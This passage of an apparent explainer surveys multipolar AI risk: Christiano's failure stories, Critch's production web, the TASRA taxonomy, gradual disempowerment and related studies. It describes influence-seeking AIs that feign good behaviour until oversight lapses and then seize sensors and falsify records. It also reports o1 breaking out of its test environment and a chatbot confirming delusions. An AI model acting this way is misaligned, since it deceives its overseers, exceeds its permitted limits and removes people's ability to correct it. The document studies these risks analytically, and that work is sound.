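He also underestimated the demand for general agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that developers make their models more agentic because users want it. It also describes how OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, so giving the model a limited task did not limit the means it used.

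Several other predictions held up well. Developers usually train models centrally and release fixed versions. They shape those models with systems that predict what people will approve of, as Drexler recommended. Several companies have been automating their AI research piece by piece. Most commercial agents also resemble his bounded products more than the agents he argued against, since they take a job from a customer and stop when it is done.

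Drexler's expectation that people would keep approving important decisions is harder to judge. Company boards still choose strategies, but programmers let coding agents run commands without asking because constant approval takes too long. Human approval is again the slowest step, as Branwen argued, although so far this mostly affects decisions that Drexler would call tactical.

### Patchwork AGI

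In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the idea of distributed ability to groups of AI agents. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third run the calculations, while a fourth coordinates the work. Buyers have a reason to combine agents this way if cheap specialists are good enough for most jobs.

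The hypothesis exposes a gap in current safety work, which mostly tests and aligns one model at a time. Every agent in a group could pass its tests while the group acquired abilities that no developer had examined. There might be no company that owned the group or could switch it off.

Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose safeguards for the market where agents trade. They would confine agents to "sandbox" economies, either sealed off from the human economy or connected to it through controlled channels. Transactions inside would follow set rules, auditors could inspect the records, each agent would have a lasting reputation, and humans would oversee the system. The heat-pump factory's purchasing agent could deal only with suppliers' agents whose identity and history were on record. An abnormal burst of orders would trigger a circuit breaker, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange,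 and a large payment to the outside world would need a person's approval.

Under such rules, the market could have lowered the polluting supplier's reputation or charged it for the damage, if someone had reported the dumping. The rules would do less about harm that nobody measures, and agents might collude to evade them (see "Would many AI systems keep one another in check?"). A powerful general model could also make much of the trade unnecessary, since a company that could run every step on one model would not need to buy from outside suppliers.

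The safeguards also face the same competitive pressure as the factory's managers. A sealed market is safest but of little use to a company that needs real parts, and each connection to the outside makes it less secure. A marketplace that requires audits and signatures will be slower and more expensive than one that does not, so traders have a reason to leave it. Unless governments impose the rules on every marketplace, or one operator becomes too large to avoid, the strictest marketplace may handle the least trade.

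## Failure stories in which no single AI or company is to blame

Drexler expected people to keep choosing among plans offered by AI services. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described how they could do so and still lose control of where their society was heading. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) assumes that companies and governments have put AI to work widely before researchers have solved alignment. People then lose control slowly, and this may end in a sudden collapse. Christiano rejects the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone.

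### Getting what you can measure

The slow part begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. An AI can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and counting which ones work. It can't learn this way to help Bob judge whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can score the answer soon enough. Similarly, police can count reported crimes more easily than the crimes they prevent. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well we pursue the two kinds of goals, since it can try a huge range of strategies for raising any number it can observe.

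Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce complaints. At first the AI sends patrols to the right streets. Once it runs out of such improvements, it can reduce complaints further only by hiding the force's failures, making it harder to complain and intimidating people who try. Investors have a similar problem. They own shares in increasingly profitable corporations, but when they spend the profits to change the world, their advisers merely convince them that something has changed.

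People notice some of this and improve the measures, which works until the measures become too complicated to repair without AI, but the AI that repairs them is also pursuing something measurable. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Most people get richer for a while, so well-informed observers can disagree in good faith about whether anything has gone wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and there may be no moment when everyone agrees it has happened.

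The argument depends on measures failing faster than people can improve them. Christiano gives reasons to expect this but doesn't estimate how fast the measures would fail, and AI that helped people judge results better would slow the failure.

### Influence-seekers and correlated failure

The sudden part concerns AI that seeks influence for its own sake. Developers train a model by searching through many possible ways of behaving and keeping those that score well. An influence-seeking model would also score well, because doing a job properly is a good way to get more responsibility. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such a model. Many different goals would give a system reason to seek influence, while few would match what its developers intended. But training changes a model gradually, so it may learn roughly the right goal before it is clever enough to benefit from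 seeking influence. Still, he finds it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by default.

AI systems that seek influence would be hard to remove. If companies give more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way to gain influence. Testing helps only while the testers understand more than the system they are testing. When people can no longer keep up, AI has to do the testing, and the AI testers may also seek influence.

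For years these systems do useful work. Now and then one fails openly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. If people handle the small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would justify an expensive response. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack disables some of the systems that society depends on. The disruption pushes other systems into conditions they never met in training, and they fail as well. Influence-seeking systems had behaved because humans could still punish them, and now they all lose that reason at once. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure, and it can happen without the systems plotting together. There might not be any visible destruction, since generals could give an order one day and find that their automated army ignores it.

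Whether this scenario is multipolar depends on how fast AI improves. *What failure looks like* acknowledges that if progress is fast enough, the same problems would arise inside one AI lab instead of across the world, which would make the story similar to *AI 2027*.

### A world of patched sensors

In April 2021 Christiano published a second story, in which society handles AI more competently than he expected and no AI has a hidden goal. Each system tries to produce results that people will judge to be good in hindsight.

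AI starts to run factories, shipping and construction. People soon stop understanding the designs, so they judge them by results. Some of the early results are fake. A financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt its communications so that the reports still look good.

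Each failure has an obvious remedy that works. Developers penalise an AI whenever someone later uncovers a fraud, so it learns to avoid frauds that people would eventually discover. They also audit the auditors and check the city's reports against satellites and a hundred extra cameras. Meanwhile, the new factories mostly make parts for other factories, and human executives can explain their companies only with talking points from AI. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. When untraceable drones threaten to rob and kidnap people, a new surveillance system makes the drones' owners liable and the danger passes, although no human understands how the system works.

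By this stage machines have built most of the sensors and the networks that carry their data. People train AI watchdogs to warn them of hidden dangers, but each watchdog either always reports a danger or always reassures, depending on how it was trained. Nobody can tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI. In the end the machines take over the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the records with reports that everything is perfect. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

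Christiano did not consider this the most likely way for things to go wrong, partly because he doubted that society would be so competent. The story takes about three years from when the world becomes slightly strange. He guessed that the real process would take between three and 30 years, and that a slower one would be much less dangerous because people would have time to fix things.

In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he explained why people could not simply reverse course. He compared the situation to having delegated the world's work to 100 billion employees. Nobody else can do the work, the employees are strong enough to stop anyone who tries to fire them, and almost everyone who does anything in the world is on their side.

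### The production web

Christiano posted his second story after reading a similar one by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. In Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), several technology companies sell software that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. The managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that do not adopt it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives.

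Automated firms negotiate faster than firms run by people, and they increasingly trade with one another. Mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing companies form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. One company develops an assistant for engineers that also improves the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the web's workers. The workers leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become very cheap.

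The firms now find bank transfers too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Courts see falling prices and find no harm to consumers. By the time people are sure that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are well defended and everyone depends on them for basic needs. The firms then use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, all of which machines can do without.

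Critch retells the story with changes, but people die out in every version. In one, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, until countries with looser rules attract the business and the stricter countries give way. A much faster version begins with trading software that owns itself and ends in the second year with factories that build more factories across the Earth.

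### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch calls what the versions share a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whichever agent fills each role. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, which makes the process robust. It is also agent-agnostic, because different people can lead at different times. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce, which works as a control loop because firms that slow down lose business to those that do not.

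To test this idea, suppose the web has ten steelmakers and one decides that a person must approve every contract. The approvals slow it down, as the managers' checks did in the heat-pump factory, so the building companies' software buys elsewhere. Before long the cautious steelmaker closes or drops its rule. The other nine make the steel, and the story continues as before. *TASRA*, a 2023 paper by Critch and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, adds such firms to the story. In its version, idealists who insist on human workers quickly fall behind because they cannot match their competitors' prices.

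The test would come out differently if no other firm could replace the cautious one. If it were the only maker of a machine that every chip factory needed, its managers could slow the whole web and set conditions. A rule binding all ten steelmakers would also work. Critch compares this to a group going to a restaurant, where it can be easier to persuade everyone to skip it than to persuade one member. A commenter on the 2021 post objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers might rebel. Both would weaken the control loop, so the robustness of the process depends on how quickly cautious firms lose business to competitors.

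Critch's other main example is a "flash war". Two countries monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. One country's detection system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack. In one version machines retaliate automatically, and in the other human officers retaliate as instructed. Everyone dies either way, because both versions rely on deterrence by mutual threat. But an officer's judgment can matter more than it does in Critch's example. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a missile warning to be false and did not report an attack.

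### Would aligned firms starve their owners?

Christiano agreed that competition would make firms produce and invest a great deal, but he did not see why this would kill anyone. Investment eventually produces returns, he argued, and an aligned firm would give them to its shareholders. In the comments under Critch's post, he asked at what point such a firm would use its resources against their interests. If food and oxygen were running out, he thought an aligned AI would put as much effort into securing them as into building factories, and would explain the situation to the board.

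Critch replied that the board would already have told the AI not to consult it. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the members want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without holding them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach a deal.

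Competition can leave two aligned firms both worse off. In a simple example, each firm earns 10 while its AI reports to the board. If one firm alone drops the reports, it takes 5 from its rival but loses 3 to mistakes that nobody catches, so it earns 12 and the rival earns 5. If both drop them, neither takes business from the other and each earns 7. Each board does better by dropping the reports whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore end up with 7 instead of 10, even though each AI followed its instructions throughout.

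But if a firm lost more than 5 from the uncaught mistakes, neither board would drop the reports. Two firms that saw themselves heading for extinction would therefore stop. With a thousand firms, though, each firm's carelessness adds only about a thousandth of the common danger, so a board could rationally continue even if the total harm were enormous.

Carl Shulman, another researcher who joined the discussion, argued that only a few decision-makers matter. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan then produced more than $40 trillion of the world's $130 trillion in economic output, and China produced more than $14 trillion. These governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than avoiding extinction. Shulman thought they would force companies to slow down if their AI advisers were honest enough to warn them of the danger. He accepted that the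 United States and China might still knowingly take huge risks and wreck the world, but he thought they probably would not.

Christiano and Critch also disagreed about what counts as aligned. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns that small imperfections add up. If an AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of getting each decision right, its chance of getting 10,000 in a row right is about 37 per cent, and its chance of getting a million right is practically zero. This assumes that every error matters and nobody corrects any of them. Christiano answered that an AI which keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want is a clear case of misalignment. He added that alignment research has failed at its main task if an AI does good things only when someone can check.

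They also disagreed about how much of an advantage a firm gains by ignoring human needs. Christiano thought it was tiny. He estimated that if one person saves 95 per cent of their income while others save 99, that person's share of the economy falls by only about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is closer to a third.) Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but feared that groups focused on growth would pull ahead early and that their rivals would copy them. He suggested that the parts of rival societies focused on production might cooperate better with one another than the societies themselves could. Christiano asked for a concrete case, objecting that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose money, so competition would not favour it. Critch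 suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but he did not show why such deals would leave people out.

Christiano's conclusion depends on AI that stays loyal when nobody is checking and is not much slower as a result. Critch's depends on alignment that weakens as checks lapse, a large reward for dropping them, and boards and governments that cannot agree to stop. Christiano's argument is stronger for the story as written, because a company whose owners starve is not serving them, and Critch accepted that the firms could be called misaligned. But this does not show that loyal AI will be available before competition pushes firms to rely on something worse. Rohin Shah, who summarised both researchers' stories for a newsletter, thought that either better alignment or better coordination would make the stories implausible, and Critch agreed. The remaining disagreement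 was about whether more researchers should work on alignment or on coordination.

### Sorting the stories by who is accountable

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify AI's harms to society into six types, based on who made the AI and what they expected it to do.

| Type | Who made the AI, and what they expected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Many makers, none of them mainly accountable | The production web |
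| 2. Bigger than expected | One group that expected little effect on society | An advice chatbot that leads many young people to quit their jobs |
| 3. Worse than expected | One group that expected a large and mostly good effect | An email assistant that teaches people to distrust one another |
| 4. Wilful indifference | One group that foresaw harm and carried on | A company that profits from problems it creates for its users |
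| 5. Criminal weaponisation | A non-state group that intended harm | Terrorism |
| 6. State weaponisation | A state that intended harm | War or repression |

The "flash crash" of 2010 was a real but mild example of Type 1. Trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. People intervened and reversed the damage. In the production web, they could not do that because they depend on the machines they would need to stop.

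Christiano's slow failure also belongs to type 1, although parts of it would belong to other types if they happened alone. A single police force whose AI suppresses complaints would be type 3, or type 4 if its chiefs knew. His influence-seekers are harder to classify because the questions concern the makers' intentions, not the AI's. Among the single-leader catastrophes, *AI 2027* is type 4, because OpenBrain's leaders had evidence against Agent-4 and kept using it. A coup would be type 5 or 6, depending on whether the plotters held office.

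The classification matters mostly for choosing remedies. Punishing one company would not prevent type 1 harms, so Critch and Russell propose regulating algorithms as governments regulate food and drugs. They also want an institution to monitor how algorithms interact worldwide and to check that people could still shut down the automated economy. Companies would have to report their use of computing power. Critch and Russell recognise that if only some countries adopt such rules, harmful algorithms may just run in the others.

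### Later revisions

By October 2024 Critch no longer based the argument mainly on failed bargains between companies. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), he estimated about a 35 per cent chance of human extinction from losing control of one of the first human-level AI systems. He estimated another 50 per cent chance of extinction from "industrial dehumanization", in which industries that serve machines gradually displace those that serve people. In 2021 he had estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction from two or more cultures racing to relax control of their technology.

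Critch adds what he calls successionism, the acceptance of machines as humanity's successors even if people die out. He expects between 1 and 10 per cent of people to tolerate this outcome, some from selfishness or short-sightedness and others because they regard AI as humanity's children. He bases this estimate partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which is weak evidence about the public. Successionism gives him an answer to Christiano's question, because an AI could faithfully serve owners who do not mind what happens to everyone else. It does not answer Shulman, since most powerful people would still object to dying. One reader replied that the main obstacle would be getting people to agree that extinction was coming, and that AI could help with that.

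Critch proposes strengthening industries that people need and machines do not, such as agriculture, education and above all health care, where he has founded a company. These industries would have the money and the motive to lobby for human survival. Another reader asked how humans could keep that political influence after losing their economic and military power. Critch replied that they would have to keep some economic and military power, and that he gave humanity about a 15 per cent chance of surviving.

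*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts possible extinctions by whether anyone intended to kill, and if so whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. The AI category fills the gap in the older classification. The paper's story of unintended extinction also removes the shareholders from the production web. Robots become friends and colleagues, and by about 2030 many countries have recognised them as legal persons who earn and spend their own money. Humans become a minority of both consumers and voters. Solar panels replace crops because they pay better, and most people starve. Christiano's question about owners no longer applies, since few people still own the machines. However, the story adds the assumption that voters in many countries will grant robots rights without protecting their own food supply.

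An expert essay written in January for Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre at Elon University, cites the 2021 post alongside *AI 2027* as an account of how extinction could happen. The essay also describes a case between Christiano's position and Critch's, in which some companies and governments control their own AI but cannot protect people from the pollution and wars caused by AI that nobody controls. Since 2021, others have developed the idea of slow decline into a theory of institutions (see "Gradual disempowerment").

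Christiano had long expected a fairly gradual takeoff, but he has become more worried about speed. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He announced he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the risk. If he is right about the timing, there may be little time for the years of patching in his second story, and the failure could begin inside a lab before AI has spread through the economy.

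## Gradual disempowerment

Christiano and Critch told stories in which people slowly lose control of an automated society. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues tried to explain why such a loss would be hard to stop. They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people largely because they need people, and that AI will remove that need. They define disempowerment as humans losing the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, which they think could happen without any AI plotting it or any developer making a sudden breakthrough. Kulveit and colleagues published the argument as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

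### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons why institutions give people much of what they want. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work, so a government that lets its population starve soon loses the taxpayers and soldiers it needs. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

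AI could end institutions' dependence on people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left the rest to people, but AI may be able to do the rest as well. People's deliberate means of control would then weaken too. A strike does nothing to a firm without employees, a boycott by people with little money costs a shop very little, and a vote matters only if officials carry out what voters decide.

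Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, such as addictive products, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively. Because institutions influence one another, one that stops serving people can lead others to stop too. If they all do, humans might eventually be unable even to feed themselves, which is why Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome an existential catastrophe.

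The claim that most needs testing is that people would lose influence once institutions no longer depended on their work. Pensioners are only weak evidence against it. They do little paid work, and many governments treat them generously, partly because they vote. But they live in countries that still need workers, including their children and the officials who pay their pensions, and voters might fare differently if nobody's work were needed.

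### What AI would change

In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Most of the economy therefore consists of people producing things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for wages, and because she earns a wage too. If AI does the work, the money goes to whoever owns the AI, and firms have less reason to make what former workers want.

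Firms would have good reasons to replace workers with AI. It is cheap to copy, and firms don't have to pay it a minimum wage or make social security contributions for it. Expectations could speed up the change. Students who think AI will soon do legal work may not study law, and law firms that think so may not train new lawyers, so clients would have fewer human lawyers to choose from.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever and still lose control of the economy's direction. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while consumers spend twice as much as before. Their share of output falls from 70 per cent to 1.4 per cent, and a builder choosing between homes and data centres will find most of the money in data centres. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people can't get necessities, because AI firms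 outbid them for land and energy or because suppliers stop serving such a small market.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs depend on people to spread them, and those that badly harm their followers tend to disappear along with the communities that hold them. If AI can write, recommend and respond to cultural material by itself, a harmful idea could keep spreading without human followers. An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 could then fall into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. A pattern can evidently pass from one company's model to another's, though here people did much to spread it because they found Sydney fascinating.

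Human culture might also flourish and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists use modern tools to make more elaborate work and reach more people, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and, as Dafoe also argued, they have had to give something in return, such as schools and political rights. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. The plotters in the coup scenarios set out to remove that limit, but in this scenario it can disappear without anyone planning it, as ministries automate to save money, govern more predictably or keep up with rival states. The result could look like good government, with less crime and better services. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, and AI would draft and apply them.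 Voters who objected could elect someone else, but the new politician would consult much the same AI.

### A state that lives on AI taxes

Economies, cultures and governments sometimes correct one another, as when a state regulates a harmful industry. But the same connections can work against people. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to influence policy and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues add that using one institution to repair another may only move the problem. Their main example is a government that tries to protect people from automation.

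As firms replace workers with AI, the government taxes AI firms and pays citizens an income, which changes its incentives. Suppose it raised 100 a year before automation, with 80 from workers and 20 from companies, and now raises 10 from people and 90 from AI firms. If a tenth of the workforce went on strike for a year, the government would have lost 8 before automation but would lose only 1 now. If companies moved a tenth of their business abroad, it would have lost 2 before and would lose 9 now. Ministers therefore have more reason than before to worry about upsetting AI firms, and less reason to worry about upsetting workers.

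The firms can ask for cheaper electricity, or an end to rules that require a human to approve loans and medical treatment. These concessions let them replace more workers, which makes the government even more dependent on them. Spending on schools becomes harder to justify because educating a child no longer brings in much tax. The firms can spend profits on lobbying and media. A government that pays everyone's income can threaten to withhold it from protesters.

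Voters could break this loop, since nearly all of them would have a reason to elect a government that protected their payments. The closest real comparison is rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue. Their rulers need little tax from citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, so they tend to be less accountable. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a large change in who pays for them.

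AI would be a harder test than oil. Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army. An oil company also can't move its oil field, whereas an AI firm may be able to move much of its computing to a country with lower taxes. Governments could all agree to tax AI firms heavily, but each gains by undercutting the others. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues regard taxes on AI revenue and rules requiring human oversight mostly as stopgaps. Countries that gave up some of AI's benefits to protect their citizens might fall behind countries whose citizens had the least power.

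### Obedient AI, owners and advocates

Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment. The tax loop can operate even when every AI does what its user asks. One system cuts a bank's costs, another drafts the bank's request for lighter rules, and a third correctly tells the minister how much revenue would disappear if the bank left. Together, these actions reduce citizens' influence, although none of the users asked for that.

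This is convincing if alignment just means obedience, because obedient AI strengthens whoever gives the orders. But then the owners and officials who give the orders remain in control, so most people are disempowered but humanity as a whole is not. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may come to act too fast and in ways too complex for anyone to oversee.

The argument for gradual disempowerment is weaker if AI gives honest advice about consequences. Such an AI could show ministers and voters the loop's effects and help governments negotiate a common tax, much as Carl Shulman suggested in reply to Critch. Governments might understand the danger and still fail to agree, but aligned AI could make agreement much more likely. An AI that refused to help weaken citizens might do even more, provided that customers did not switch to one that would help.

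People might also keep control through what they own. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, argues against this using the example of the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed rich, however, so the example is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

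Relative disempowerment remains possible even if Tyler Cowen is right that many jobs will still need humans, because people could keep their jobs while their share of the economy shrank. Cowen is among the economists who doubt that human work will lose its value.

Another proposal is to give each person an AI advocate that keeps track of new laws, negotiates and lobbies on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues include such advocates among their remedies. Advocates would make up for people's slowness, but they would also need something to offer in a negotiation. If nobody wants a person's labour and that person has no money, the advocate can rely only on their vote and legal rights. Advocates would therefore be most useful if they were introduced while people still had bargaining power.

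### The intelligence curse

The comparison with oil is central to *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays published three months later. Drago and Laine (2025) argue that once AI can do all the work, powerful people will lose their incentive to invest in everyone else, just as the rulers of resource-rich countries often neglect their citizens.

Drago and Laine expect the change to begin in large white-collar firms, through a process they call pyramid replacement. In their example, a system released in 2030 works 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better than any junior employee and costs 10,000 dollars a year, a saving of at least 80 per cent. Most firms start by hiring fewer graduates, and then none, without firing anyone. A recession or a bad quarter gives them an excuse to lay off the remaining juniors, and as the systems improve, middle managers follow. Eventually only the top executives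 are left, and a few boards replace even them. They accept that regulation, unions or cautious managers could slow this down, and they call the final stage their most speculative.

It is easier to say who is to blame in "The Intelligence Curse" than in "Gradual Disempowerment". In "The Intelligence Curse", states and companies with AI, capital and resources stop caring about everyone else, so the outcome resembles a power grab by many people at once. "Gradual Disempowerment" allows for a future in which even the powerful have lost control.

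The remedies also differ in emphasis. Drago and Laine want to build defences against AI catastrophes, partly because fear of catastrophe leads people to demand central control. They also want developers to favour AI that makes workers more productive over AI that replaces them, and in the long run to give each person an AI aligned to that individual. This would keep people economically useful for longer, but firms would still have a reason to replace them if AI could do the same work more cheaply.

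### Accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University contrasts decisive risk, in which a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt catastrophe, with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes a sudden collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Faked videos and targeted propaganda have destroyed trust, governments watch everyone, and badly secured household devices give criminals a way into larger networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger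 wars.

Chin treats gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk as a single pathway, "gradual loss of control", but they involve opposite kinds of failure. In Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, society collapses because its institutions work badly, whereas under gradual disempowerment institutions may work extremely well for purposes that no longer include people. Stronger power grids and better defences against hacking would therefore reduce accumulative risk but do little about gradual disempowerment.

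Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. That connectedness explains how a crisis could become global, but not why recovery would be impossible, and the world did recover from the worst of the pandemic.

### Would people resist?

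Both theories face the objection that people would fight back. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that they include only feedback that makes the danger worse and almost no organised resistance. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when farm workers destroyed threshing machines. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps cushioning job losses better than the United States. He uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval, caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, that is large enough to change the technology's development before it arrives.

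The charge is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes protests and riots, although they hasten the collapse, and she allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss revolution, but they expect AI surveillance and automated police to make it much harder. Jedlička himself acknowledges that the historical revolts did not stop the machines.

Jedlička is right, though, that neither theory does much to explain who would resist or when they might succeed. Timing matters because a strike works only while employers need the strikers. Screenwriters had leverage in 2023 because studios could not make films without them. If people organise early, they might win rules that outlast their economic importance, but once most of them are out of work, they will have mainly votes and street protests left. Jedlička concedes that disempowerment could proceed for a long time before a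 sudden revolt interrupted it.

Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) simulates gradual disempowerment. In the simulation, human institutions lose the ability to recover within 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as procedures for challenging AI decisions delay this to 25 to 35 years but do not prevent it. These results follow from the model's equations, which assume the feedback loops that Jedlička disputes, so they are not evidence that real safeguards would fail.

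### Young workers and AI

If Drago and Laine are right about the first stage, firms will cut junior hiring before they fire anyone. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of American payroll records by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, offers some support. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to that of their peers in less exposed jobs. More experienced workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

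This is close to what the first stage predicts. The estimate accounts for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a fall in its sales, but firms may have had other reasons to cut these particular jobs. Technology companies, for example, hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back.

Even a clear effect of AI on young people's jobs would establish only the first step of the argument. Young people might find other work, and societies have absorbed larger job losses in farming and manufacturing without citizens losing the vote. Good employment figures would not refute the thesis either, because Kulveit and colleagues, like Korinek, describe a path in which wages rise before they collapse.

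Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that would test the thesis more directly, including AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. The share of tax revenue that comes from wages would be another such measure, since the tax loop begins when that share falls.

### Users who defer to AI

The best evidence on individual influence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, supervised the work. The team looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, replace their own moral judgments or lead them to act against their values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations,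 and a stronger one rated the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1 per cent of those about software, which accounted for roughly 40 per cent of use. Some users sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them and later regretted it. In 0.048 per cent of conversations there were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief,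 and in 0.018 per cent that a user had acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, because people who regret taking advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

The team also classified over 500,000 older conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. New models came out around then, but the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed, and the team could not separate the causes. Users rated the potentially harmful conversations more favourably than average. Ratings were well below average when users later showed regret over something they had done, but users who had adopted false beliefs still tended to rate the conversations favourably.

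The ratings matter more to the thesis than the low rates. If customers like an assistant that decides for them, companies have a commercial reason to offer one, and the cultural part of the argument depends on such an incentive. Anthropic's own training seems to counter this incentive to some extent. When the team tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, it scored disempowering answers neither much higher nor much lower than others.

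The study covers one company's users, one conversation at a time, so it can't show whether people become more dependent over months. It also measures something different from the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. A person can lose a job and all political influence to AI while seeing the situation clearly, and Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the effects they measured. They suggest that work could link the two. Before AI replaces people, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If the teams win because their human members let the AI decide, a growing share of the economy's output will reflect judgments that no person made.

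## AI as a normal technology

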